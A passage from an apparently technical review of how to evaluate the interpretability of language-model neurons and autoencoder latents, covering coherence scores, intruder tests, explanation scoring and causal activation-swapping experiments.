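This works only if the list also contains words like "road" and "speed". Suppose a neuron promotes British and American spellings of all sorts of words, and its list consists of five such pairs, such as "colour" and "color" or "centre" and "center". If each pair has an NPMI of −0.10 and all other combinations score 0, the average NPMI is −0.01. C_V is 0.28, slightly below the 0.32 that ten unrelated words would get, even though most people could describe this neuron in a few words.

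A narrow counting window can also miss the connection between related words. Hoyle and colleagues found that "medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients" was among the topics on which NPMI and human raters disagreed most. People gave it an average rating of 2.80 out of 3, and 96 per cent of them spotted a word added to it, but its NPMI was only 0.13. This is probably because the words often share an article without appearing within ten words of each other. Counting again with a longer window is an easy way to check, and Röder and colleagues found that NPMI still agrees well with human ratings when the window is longer than 50 words.

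Some neurons respond to text that contains hardly any words to count. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active on common words with inserted or substituted letters, on irregular strings of letters, and on unusual runs of vowels or consonants. Most of these strings will be missing from any reference corpus. Another neuron in the same layer is active on the "#" that opens a comment in Python code and on the "+" that marks an added line in a record of code changes. Programs that prepare a corpus for word counts normally remove such symbols.

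The warning sign in all these cases is a low score for a list that a person can label at a glance. Before calling such a neuron incoherent, a careful user should read the list, merge spelling variants and check how many of the original tokens the score covers. If it covers four out of ten, the result is closer to a missing value than to a low score. Embedding similarity can identify some of these neurons, and edit distance, which compares spellings, can identify others.

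### Different forms of one word

Inflected forms cause the opposite problem. A list of them can score very well, because a text that contains "prohibits" is quite likely to contain "prohibited" as well. In *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017) built a deliberately crude topic model by grouping words with similar embeddings. One of its topics began "prohibited, forbid, prohibiting, prohibits, violated".

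This crude model had the highest NPMI of the five tested. It scored 0.18 on news articles and 0.17 on a varied collection of British texts, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for LDA. But its topics described the documents badly. Workers saw part of a news article with four topics and tried to pick out the one that did not belong. They succeeded 84 per cent of the time with LDA and 39 per cent with the crude model, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

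Much of this failure probably comes from how the crude model assigns topics to documents, not only from inflections. The experiment still shows that related words can describe a text poorly. For neurons, cutting words to their base forms before scoring can reduce inflated coherence scores. If ten words shrink to two or three, the neuron may well be tied to a particular word, which is a narrower claim than being tied to a topic.

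### Two themes in one list

Averaging NPMI over word pairs hides how the high-scoring pairs are grouped. Suppose a neuron's list has five words about film and five about football, with an NPMI of 0.30 for every pair within a theme and 0 for every pair across themes. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a theme, so the list scores 20 × 0.30 / 45 = 0.133. A vague list in which every pair has an NPMI of 0.133 gets the same score, even though the first list has two easily named subjects and the vague one may have none. C_V doesn't favor the two-theme list either, giving it 0.60 and the vague one 0.65.

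Mixed themes were also the usual fault in the medical topics that experts judged for Mimno and colleagues. The experts rated 58 topics below "good" and could mark more than one fault in each. They marked 23 as "chained", meaning that a shared word links separate concepts, as "acids" links "fatty" with "nucleic". They marked 21 as "intruded", meaning that the topic either joins unrelated groups of words arbitrarily or is good apart from a few stray words. Fifteen mixed very general terms with very specific ones, and three were random.

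UMass correctly gave a low score to one of the chained topics, which combined words about ageing with words about blood diseases, linked only by "human". The topic scored −357, against −252 for a good topic about nerve cells, because many pairs of its words never appeared in the same document. In a corpus the size of Wikipedia, most pairs of fairly common words appear together in at least a few documents, so the penalty for mixing themes would be smaller.

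Human tests can also miss a chained topic. One of the experts' bad topics was mostly about cannabis compounds but also included "cxcr4", a protein linked to them only through the word "receptors". Eight of ten experts still picked out "virus", the word that did not come from the topic, so the topic looked sound.

Looking at the individual pairs can help identify a mixture. The median pair scores 0 in the film and football list and 0.133 in the vague list. The median is useful for this diagnosis, but not as a replacement for the mean. When Röder and colleagues tried different ways to combine direct comparisons like NPMI, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.700 for the mean, 0.659 for the median and 0.482 for the minimum.

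A user can then split the list and score the parts. The film words and the football words get 0.30 each, while any part of the vague list still gets 0.133. But there are 126 ways to split ten words into two groups of five, and the best split will score well partly by luck. The scores therefore mean little until the user has split and scored random lists in the same way, just as Lim and Lauw's search needed random pools.

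### Several descriptions for one neuron

Splitting a list works only if both themes appear in it. Two recent methods use passages that activate a neuron to generate several descriptions of it. Neither uses a coherence score, but both address cases where a neuron responds to more than one theme, which a single average hides.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sample 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent by average activation, which gives more variety than taking only the very highest. They convert the passages to embeddings, sort them into five clusters, and have a language model describe what the 20 most activating passages in each cluster share. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include both quantities and indefinite articles.

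Kopf and colleagues test a description by having a language model write ten texts that fit it, then comparing the unit's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The result is an AUC, which here is the probability that a fitting text activates the unit more than a random one does. The last column of the table below gives the AUC for an earlier method, OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' for the other models.

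| Units | Best of five descriptions | Mean of five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Taking the best of five descriptions gives a higher score on average than using a single one, even if all five are meaningless. With only ten fitting texts, the AUC of a meaningless description varies by about 0.09 around 0.5, so the best of five would average about 0.61. The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is far above that, the 0.71 for Llama is somewhat above it, and the figures for latents are below it. The low figures for latents may be partly due to the AUC formula, which, as printed, gives no credit for ties, since a latent's activation is exactly zero on most text.

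For GPT-2 XL, PRISM usually finds at least one good description of a neuron. Showing that a neuron has several meanings would require at least two good descriptions, and PRISM's mean score of 0.65 is barely higher than the older method's 0.64. The score of the second-best description would be more informative than either column.

PRISM also has a polysemanticity score, which is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a neuron's five descriptions. A low value suggests several unrelated meanings. Seven people rated eight units, and their ratings broadly agreed with the score, but eight is a small sample. They gave one GPT-2 XL neuron 0.40, and its PRISM score was 0.38. Five inaccurate descriptions would also differ from one another and make a neuron look polysemantic. The number of clusters is fixed at five, so a neuron with seven meanings cannot get a description for each.

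NeuronScope does not fix the number of meanings per neuron in advance. A language model drafts broad explanations from the passages and then splits them into single conditions. The program groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group, which it rewrites up to five times, guided by how well a separate model can use it to predict the neuron's activations. Liu and colleagues found averages of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama.

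Liu and colleagues compared the method numerically with a version that leaves out the rewriting, so the comparison doesn't show that several explanations work better than one. They also analysed the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more meanings than typical neurons.

The count of meanings is also uncertain. The neuron that is active on "#" and "+" ends up with six explanations, but all six are about computer code, so someone else might count one meaning. One of the six mentions odd or empty double braces. It probably describes the highlighting, because Liu and colleagues use double braces to mark the active tokens for the language model. One of the original drafts was about calculation, with words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the final six mentions it.

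Someone who wants to keep using coherence scores can borrow the clustering step from these methods, making a word list for each group of activating passages and scoring each list separately. They still have to read the groups, because the number of clusters depends on the settings as well as on the neuron. Both methods also leave out weaker activations, where a neuron may respond to something else.

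### A different corpus, a different story

*Lessons from the Bible on Modern Topics* (2018) notes that the reference corpus for NPMI is typically a large one such as Wikipedia. A theme missing from that corpus looks incoherent, and Lim and Lauw suspected that this happened with some LLaMA neurons.

Hoyle and colleagues' topic "bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker, weeks" has an NPMI of 0.30 in the *New York Times*, which prints property listings. A neuron for property listings would probably score lower with counts from Wikipedia, which contains few of them. A small corpus can make scores less reliable even when it covers the right subject. For topics from Wikipedia articles, the correlation between NPMI and people's success at spotting an added word was 0.39 with counts from the training articles, but only 0.17 with counts from a held-out sample about 15 per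 cent as large.

If a neuron's word list comes from the text that activates it, the list can change with the text collection. The standard example is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which examined coordinates of BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone with only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a misleading label.

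The study found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that a neuron is special, since a random direction in the same space produces one about as often.

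The study also checked individual tokens, which is closer to what a word list measures. It sorted sentences into five bands by activation and tested whether a token became steadily more or less common from band to band. By chance, 1.7 per cent of neuron-token pairs would show such a trend. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent did, but only 1.9 per cent did in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some associations between neurons and tokens do hold across datasets, but most of those visible in one dataset do not.

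BERT is an old model, and these results may not apply to every kind of neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict one particular next token should behave more consistently. Its examples come from The Pile, a collection of many datasets, and every set of top examples came from at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

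Users can test a word list by making it separately from several dissimilar collections, such as web pages, fiction and code, and seeing which words recur. A list from vocabulary projection does not depend on the text, but its coherence score does, so users should calculate the score with more than one reference corpus.

### Rare words

The score for a pair of rare words can depend on a single document. In a corpus of 10,000 documents, two words that each appear in 20 would share 0.04 documents by chance, so finding none is no evidence that they are unrelated. With a smoothing constant of 10⁻¹², the pair still gets an NPMI of −0.55. If one document contains both words, the score rises to 0.35. For two words that each appear in 2,000 documents, one more or one fewer shared document makes no visible difference to the score.

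Coherence scores favour specialised words that regularly appear together over familiar ones. Hoyle and colleagues asked raters whether they knew the words in each topic, and found that topics with higher coherence scores tended to have a smaller share of raters who did (a correlation of −0.29). In the most extreme case, a list of stock-market abbreviations ("inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr" and so on) had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of only 1.60 out of 3. Raters may not have recognised that the list was sensible, since ratings of the model with the most obscure topics rose when the researchers excluded people who didn't know the words. Even then, the automatic scores exaggerated the differences between models.

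When a neuron's list includes rare words, a user can calculate how many documents each pair of words would share by chance. If most pairs are expected to share fewer than about five, the corpus is too small for that list. A user can also draw new samples of documents from the corpus, with replacement, and recalculate the score each time. If the score ranges from 0.05 to 0.30 across these samples, it cannot support a claim about one neuron.

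### Averages over many units

Studies often summarise a whole model or autoencoder by its average score, which can hide the scores of the units that matter most. In an autoencoder, for instance, a few latents may be active on almost every input while thousands of others rarely are, and a plain average counts them all equally.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested whether this makes a difference. They define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. They sampled over 28,000 latents, from all levels of dominance, across more than 600 autoencoders. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a language-model judge used it to rank three passages from lowest to highest activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

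The judge got the order right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest. Its accuracy was lower for the dominant quarter in 65.2 per cent of the autoencoders. The gap depended on the autoencoder's design. In BatchTopK autoencoders, accuracy rose from 61.5 per cent for the most dominant quarter to 69.9 per cent for the least dominant, while Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders had no significant gap.

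The overall difference of 2.3 percentage points is small, and it concerns explanations of latents, not the coherence of neurons' word lists. But it runs against what one might expect from topic models, where Mimno and colleagues found that the topics covering the most text tended to be the best. The most active units may therefore not be the easiest to interpret.

Dominant latents also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose output directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. In one autoencoder, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations tended to make the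 same test word, "aim", more likely.

Two latents with similar output directions will promote many of the same words under vocabulary projection, so an average coherence score can count one good theme several times. Grouping latents with similar directions before averaging would reduce this repeated counting.

The ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, and for more than 30 per cent in some autoencoders. If an autoencoder had 1,000 latents, ten of them might carry 30 per cent of the activation and each have an NPMI of 0.02, while the other 990 each had an NPMI of 0.25. Its coherence score would then be 0.248 as a plain average, but 0.181 if weighted by activation.

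Reporting both averages and the scores of the ten most active units takes little extra work. For neurons, a reasonable weight is the average size of the activation multiplied by the length of the output weights, since this measures how much the neuron adds to the running vector. A few hand-picked examples are no substitute for these figures, as Mimno and colleagues warn that the common habit of showing only a few topics can hide that as many as 10 per cent are too bad to show anyone.

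## Testing neurons with passages instead of word lists

Researchers can also test topics without co-occurrence counts by asking people to spot a word that was added to a topic's top words. Interpretability researchers have adapted this intruder test to whole passages, so the judge sees each word in context.

### Word intrusion

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Gerrish and colleagues showed people six words in random order. Five were a topic's most probable words. The sixth, the intruder, had a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so people could not pick it out just because it was rare. Most people quickly choose "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but can only guess at the intruder in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

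Eight workers judged each set, and a topic's score was the share who found the intruder. One topic included "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words, so the topic scored at most 12.5 per cent. A single stray word can push an otherwise clear list below chance, but would only partly reduce its average NPMI. A score well below chance often indicates a stray word rather than a meaningless list.

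Chang and colleagues told people to focus on the meanings of words and ignore grammar and spelling. That instruction suits topics, but tests of neurons should omit it. Without it, people could recognise a list of relative pronouns or of British and American spellings, both of which co-occurrence scores may miss.

By 2017, researchers were also using word intrusion on single dimensions of word embeddings, a close precedent for judging one neuron at a time. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained a sparse autoencoder to turn 300-dimensional embeddings into sparse 1,000-dimensional ones. They sampled 300 of the new dimensions and took the four words with the highest values in each. To each set they added an intruder, a word that ranked in the bottom half of that dimension and the top tenth of another. Three workers judged each set, and the majority choice counted.

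| Dimensions tested | Correct, starting from GloVe | Correct, starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 23% | 26% |
| An earlier sparse method | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

A random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time, so people found almost no meaning in the original dimensions. Yet all three workers chose the same word in 22 per cent of the original GloVe sets, compared with 4 per cent expected by chance. People seem to find an odd one out even among unrelated words, and often choose the same one. Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that a dimension means something.

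Subramanian and colleagues chose the autoencoder's settings with a coherence measure from Lau and colleagues, which helped them select a model whose individual coordinates people could understand. They had to limit the optimisation because the settings with the highest coherence reconstructed the embeddings badly. The comparison with the earlier sparse method is a little unfair, since that method ran with its recommended settings and was not tuned this way.

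Word intrusion remained in use for embeddings. Templeton (2020) used it as the main measure of interpretability in *Word Equations*, while warning that any such metric is imperfect.

### Four passages and an intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, replace the words with passages of 32 tokens. They sort the passages that activate a latent into deciles by activation strength. For each trial, they pick a decile at random, draw four passages from it, and add an intruder, a passage that activates other latents but not this one. They highlight the tokens that activate the latent in the four real passages, and about as many randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy at identifying the intruder, averaged over the deciles.

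The test uses passages because many latents are active on several tokens in a passage, sometimes adjacent ones, and a list of single words would separate those tokens. It would also split compound terms such as "prime factors", which some neurons respond to.

The test also doesn't use written explanations. A poor explanation can make a clear latent look bad, and some latents may be easy to recognise but hard to describe in a sentence.

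Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent for passages from the highest deciles, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A third of the latents scored over 80 per cent, and one in seven scored under 30 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. This is higher than the correlations between NPMI and human ratings of single topics, but here the people and the model did the same task, which makes agreement easier.

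The human scores are rough because each latent had only about 10 to 20 trials. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 65 per cent, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. The judges had also designed the test, and other people might do worse. When a model is the judge, the score depends on which model is used. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, so using it would make almost any latent look meaningless.

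In another version, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If the latent stood for one thing that is either present or absent, the judge would have to guess. Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd passage 51 per cent of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other four came from the highest, so passages that activate a latent weakly often look different from those that activate it strongly. A word list made only from the strongest activations may therefore describe only part of what a unit does.

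In the reverse case, when a strongly activating passage was placed among weak ones, accuracy fell to about 13 per cent, below chance. Perhaps the strong passage was the clearest example of the pattern, so the judge rejected one of the vaguer passages instead.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that needs less compute. It uses a small embedding model to check whether activating passages resemble one another more than they resemble other text, much like the mean embedding cosine for word lists. This score correlated with the human intruder scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. They suspect that the embedding model mostly compares whole passages and gives too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

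### Scores for written explanations

The more common approach is to have a language model write an explanation of a unit and then test how well the explanation predicts the unit's activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A model given only the explanation predicts the neuron's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues did the work, acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

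Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Both need only yes-or-no answers. They estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost about $600 to $700 with either test, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation. SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders used in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), also uses a detection-type test for its interpretability score.

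| Test | The judge's task | What it can detect that a word-list score cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Passage intruder | Find the passage that does not activate the unit | A shared pattern in the surrounding text |
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token from the explanation | An explanation that predicts activity at the wrong tokens or strengths |
| Detection | Decide from the explanation whether a passage activates the unit | An explanation that fits the wrong range of texts |
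| Fuzzing | Decide from the explanation whether the right tokens are highlighted | An explanation with the right subject but the wrong tokens |

A 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Detection could distinguish both from the correct explanation if the test passages included "bus stop" and "won't stop". But random passages seldom contain "stop", so a test that uses them as negative examples may easily fail to show that an explanation is too broad.

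The same problem can affect a plausible topic label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia, a public collection of neuron and latent explanations, had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the latent, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. This case was chosen to illustrate the advantages of the paper's method, so it does not show how common such errors are.

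Paulo and colleagues compared scoring methods with human ratings of explanations and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. They also found that explanations of latents scored significantly higher than explanations of neurons, even when they counted a neuron as active only if it was among the most active ones on a token.

For some units, however, word lists are more useful than passages. One latent in the EleutherAI post was active on function words and punctuation marks, and a language model found no useful pattern in the passages. The latent promoted "her", "she", "herself" and "hers", which made its role fairly obvious. An output-side word list would identify this latent immediately if it included stop words. Causal tests are needed to determine whether promoting those words changes the model's predictions.

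### How an intruder test can go wrong

A judge can find the intruder without understanding what the passages have in common. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the test to a model that predicts protein structure. They gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stretches of 33 amino acids from protein chains instead of text passages, along with some notes about the protein.

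Across 5,640 trials with 141 latents, the judge found the intruder 34.3 per cent of the time. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3 per cent of the time. The judge reached 50 per cent accuracy on 17 latents, and the rule did so on 16 of those.

In 150 trials, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the real examples. The judge was right in only 15.3 per cent of these, no better than guessing. It apparently relied on the highlighted amino acids and made little use of what surrounded them. The prompt probably encouraged this, because it told the judge to consider the identity of the amino acids first.

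A judge of language-model neurons could take the same shortcut by comparing only the highlighted words. A neuron active on "bank" everywhere would then pass as easily as one active on "bank" only in financial texts, and the passage test would reveal little more than a word list. A harder test would use a passage about a river bank as the intruder, after checking that it does not activate the neuron.

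The highlighting can also reveal which passage is the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook centred each real example on the residue where the latent was most active. If they had highlighted the intruder at random, a rule based only on the positions of the highlights would have identified it 80.4 per cent of the time. They instead copied a real pattern of highlights into the intruder, which reduced the rule's accuracy to 20.4 per cent. Paulo and Belrose used random highlights. Their passages may not have had the same problem, but if a latent is usually active on adjacent tokens, scattered highlights could still reveal the intruder.

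In the protein study, 5.8 per cent of the intruders were not true intruders, because the latent was active somewhere in them. Excluding these trials lowered the judge's overall accuracy only from 34.3 to 34.0 per cent, but they made up 22 of the 24 trials for one latent. This could be a bigger problem for neurons. A latent's activation is exactly zero on most text, while a GPT-2 neuron usually has at least a small activation, so the researcher has to decide what counts as inactive. For LLaMA neurons, strongly negative activations need a separate test.

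Scores on this test can depend more on technical settings than on the latent. Jedryszek and Crook ran it on 20 latents known to respond to particular amino acids. The judge was right 17 per cent of the time when it could write only 16 tokens, and 97 per cent of the time when it could write 512. If they hadn't already known what the latents responded to, the low scores would have looked like evidence that the latents were meaningless. Accuracy also rose from 28 per cent when the intruder came first in the list to 40 per cent when it came last.

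Even a perfect judge can give a high score to a neuron with two meanings. Suppose half of a neuron's activating passages are about film and half are about football, and the intruder is about cooking. If the four real passages all share a subject or split evenly between the two, the intruder is the only passage without a partner, and the judge finds it. If they split three to one, the judge has to guess between the intruder and the lone film or football passage. The expected accuracy is 75 per cent, which is above the human average for SmolLM2's latents. With four equally common subjects, it would be about 46 per cent, more than twice the chance level. It is therefore worth reading the passages as well as counting correct answers.

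The test also leaves out similar passages that do not activate the neuron. A neuron active on one film review in a hundred could pass the test with four film reviews and an intruder about football. Detection can reveal this only if its negative examples include other film reviews.

### New passages, new scores

Scores based on passages can change considerably when new passages are sampled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same latents from two language models on several random draws of passages. The study measured repeatability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, with 1 being perfect. Because this share is estimated, the value can come out slightly below zero.

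| Score | Repeatability with new passages | Repeatability with a reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.05 to −0.02 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.82 to 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.16 to 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.27 |

For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so this problem is easy to miss. Fuzzing scores also changed a lot when only the wording of the explanation changed, even though fuzzing had correlated best with human ratings in the earlier comparison.

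These results concern explanations of latents, and the study did not include the intruder test. But they are a good reason not to base a claim about one neuron on a single sample of passages. Repeating the test with several new samples and reporting the range would help. The coherence score of a vocabulary projection does not have this problem, since the same weights and reference corpus always produce the same list and score, but it can still be a consistently poor guide to what the neuron does.

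### Beyond the strongest activations

Showing judges only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly makes the test easier but less informative. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from these passages were concise and specific but predicted weaker activations less well. Explanations written from passages across the full range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad. A test that uses only the top passages would not reveal this difference.

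*Beyond Top Activations*, presented by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues at a computer-vision conference in 2026, describes a cheaper way for people to judge explanations across all inputs. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), describes the target as the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept in each image. The score falls if the concept often appears without activating the neuron, or if the neuron is often active without the concept. Paying three people to label every image would have cost about $600 for one neuron and one explanation.

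Random sampling saves money but works poorly for rare concepts, because a small sample may contain no examples of them. The method instead favours images that activate the neuron strongly and that a cheap model rates as likely to contain the concept. It then weights each answer to correct for the uneven sampling. An image that is ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be under random sampling counts a tenth as much.

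Rater errors are also a serious problem for rare concepts. In the earlier version's tests, raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, one rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them but also mark 1,287 images that do not contain it. The method therefore combines several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to appear there.

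Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the sampling cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13 and that the better use of ratings cuts the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3, which together reduce the total number of ratings about 40-fold. The experiments used vision networks, so the reductions may differ for language models. The same approach could work with passages if a classifier that takes little compute can estimate which ones fit the explanation.

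## Testing whether a neuron detects the concept and affects the output

Someone who calls a neuron a "cinema neuron" usually means more than that its top words or passages share a theme. They usually expect at least four things of the neuron, which researchers can check separately.

| Expectation | Check | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron is active only on the concept | Collect varied text that activates it | Much of the text is about something else |
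| The neuron is active whenever the concept appears | Find or write new text about the concept | The neuron is often inactive |
| The neuron affects the output as predicted | Change its activation and run the model | The expected words change no more than with a control |
| The neuron learned its role in training | Repeat the procedure on a network with random weights | The random network scores about as well |

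*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes three claims about a sentiment latent: it predicts the sentiment of a text, it lets someone steer the model towards a sentiment, or the model uses it to reach its own decision about sentiment. Each claim needs its own test, because a unit can pass one and fail another. Most work tests only prediction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes the interpretation of latents as still predominantly correlational, because it relies on top-activating examples rather than experiments that change the network. A coherence score does not cover any of the rows in the table.

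### Active on the concept, and only on it

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent of about 300,000.

For each explanation, the group used GPT-3.5 to list 20 matching words or phrases and write a sentence containing each. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether that text matched the explanation. They counted the neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero.

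On average, 64 per cent of the strings that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and 50 per cent of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56. It was zero when the group paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations contain information about their neurons. The 50 per cent figure depends on how many sentences of each kind are in the test, so it is not a frequency in ordinary text. A current model would probably write better explanations than GPT-4, which is now old.

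An explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used ten passages, five with the highest activations and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5 per cent, so the score will almost never reflect the mistake. A test that includes both years equally often would reveal it. Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so nobody could have used the score to pick out the reliable explanations in this group. However, all 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range leaves little room for a correlation.

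Some of the errors also show how word lists can mislead. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended not to activate on days that did not follow "on". A list of weekdays would get a very high NPMI, yet this neuron seems to respond to something closer to a type of phrase. Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, was about equally active on "major", "drastic" and "enormous". Huang and colleagues read 100 explanations with errors of this kind and found opposites in at least six. Opposites often occur in the same texts, so a list that mixes "minor" with "major" could be quite coherent and still lead a reader to the wrong label. In most of the other cases, the extra text had its own theme, unrelated to the explanation, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

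### Latents that miss similar text

Top passages and the intruder test cannot show how much similar text a unit misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this for latents in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, but no explanation of the latent, and had it write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the latent.

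They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The test used only ten passages per latent, but a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would score 0.5 or less only about once in 600 tries. Sensitivity and interpretability were only weakly correlated (0.24).

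The new passages might fail to activate a latent because they don't resemble the old ones. Human raters checked 62 passages that had failed to activate their latents, without knowing where each passage came from. They called 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate the latent. So at least for interpretable latents, the failures seem to come from the latents rather than the passages.

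One known reason a latent misses examples of its concept is absorption. An autoencoder may have one latent for mathematics and another for algebra. Training rewards it for keeping few latents active, so the mathematics latent may stay inactive on algebra. Its top-word list could still be perfectly coherent, and a reader couldn't tell from it that algebra was missing. Absorption probably gets worse as autoencoders grow. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

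These averages cover only fairly common latents that remain active on short passages. The filter removed 79 per cent of latents in the widest autoencoders, so 6 per cent (82 of 1,347) is not a reliable estimate of the rate for all latents.

What counts as similar text depends on the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* notes that a latent for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking it when the words change, while a latent for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced. A claim that a neuron detects the topic of cinema falls in between. The neuron should respond to a film review that contains none of its top ten words, and a researcher can write such reviews to test this.

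### Swapping activations between sentences

To find out whether a model uses a neuron, one has to change the neuron's activation and watch the output. Huang and colleagues did this by copying activations from one sentence to another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", recorded the neuron's activation, and inserted it while the model processed the 2023 sentence. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, it should then output 2001.

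They designed such tasks for common concepts such as numbers, places and verbs, which cover about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept, they ranked neurons by the score of the matching explanation and swapped a growing share of them, starting with the top 1 per cent. They compared the results with those for random neurons and for neurons that were highly active only on the concept's words.

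Neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they did better than random but still far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect. The comparison slightly favours neurons chosen by their activations, because the researchers measured the match on words from the test itself. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted.

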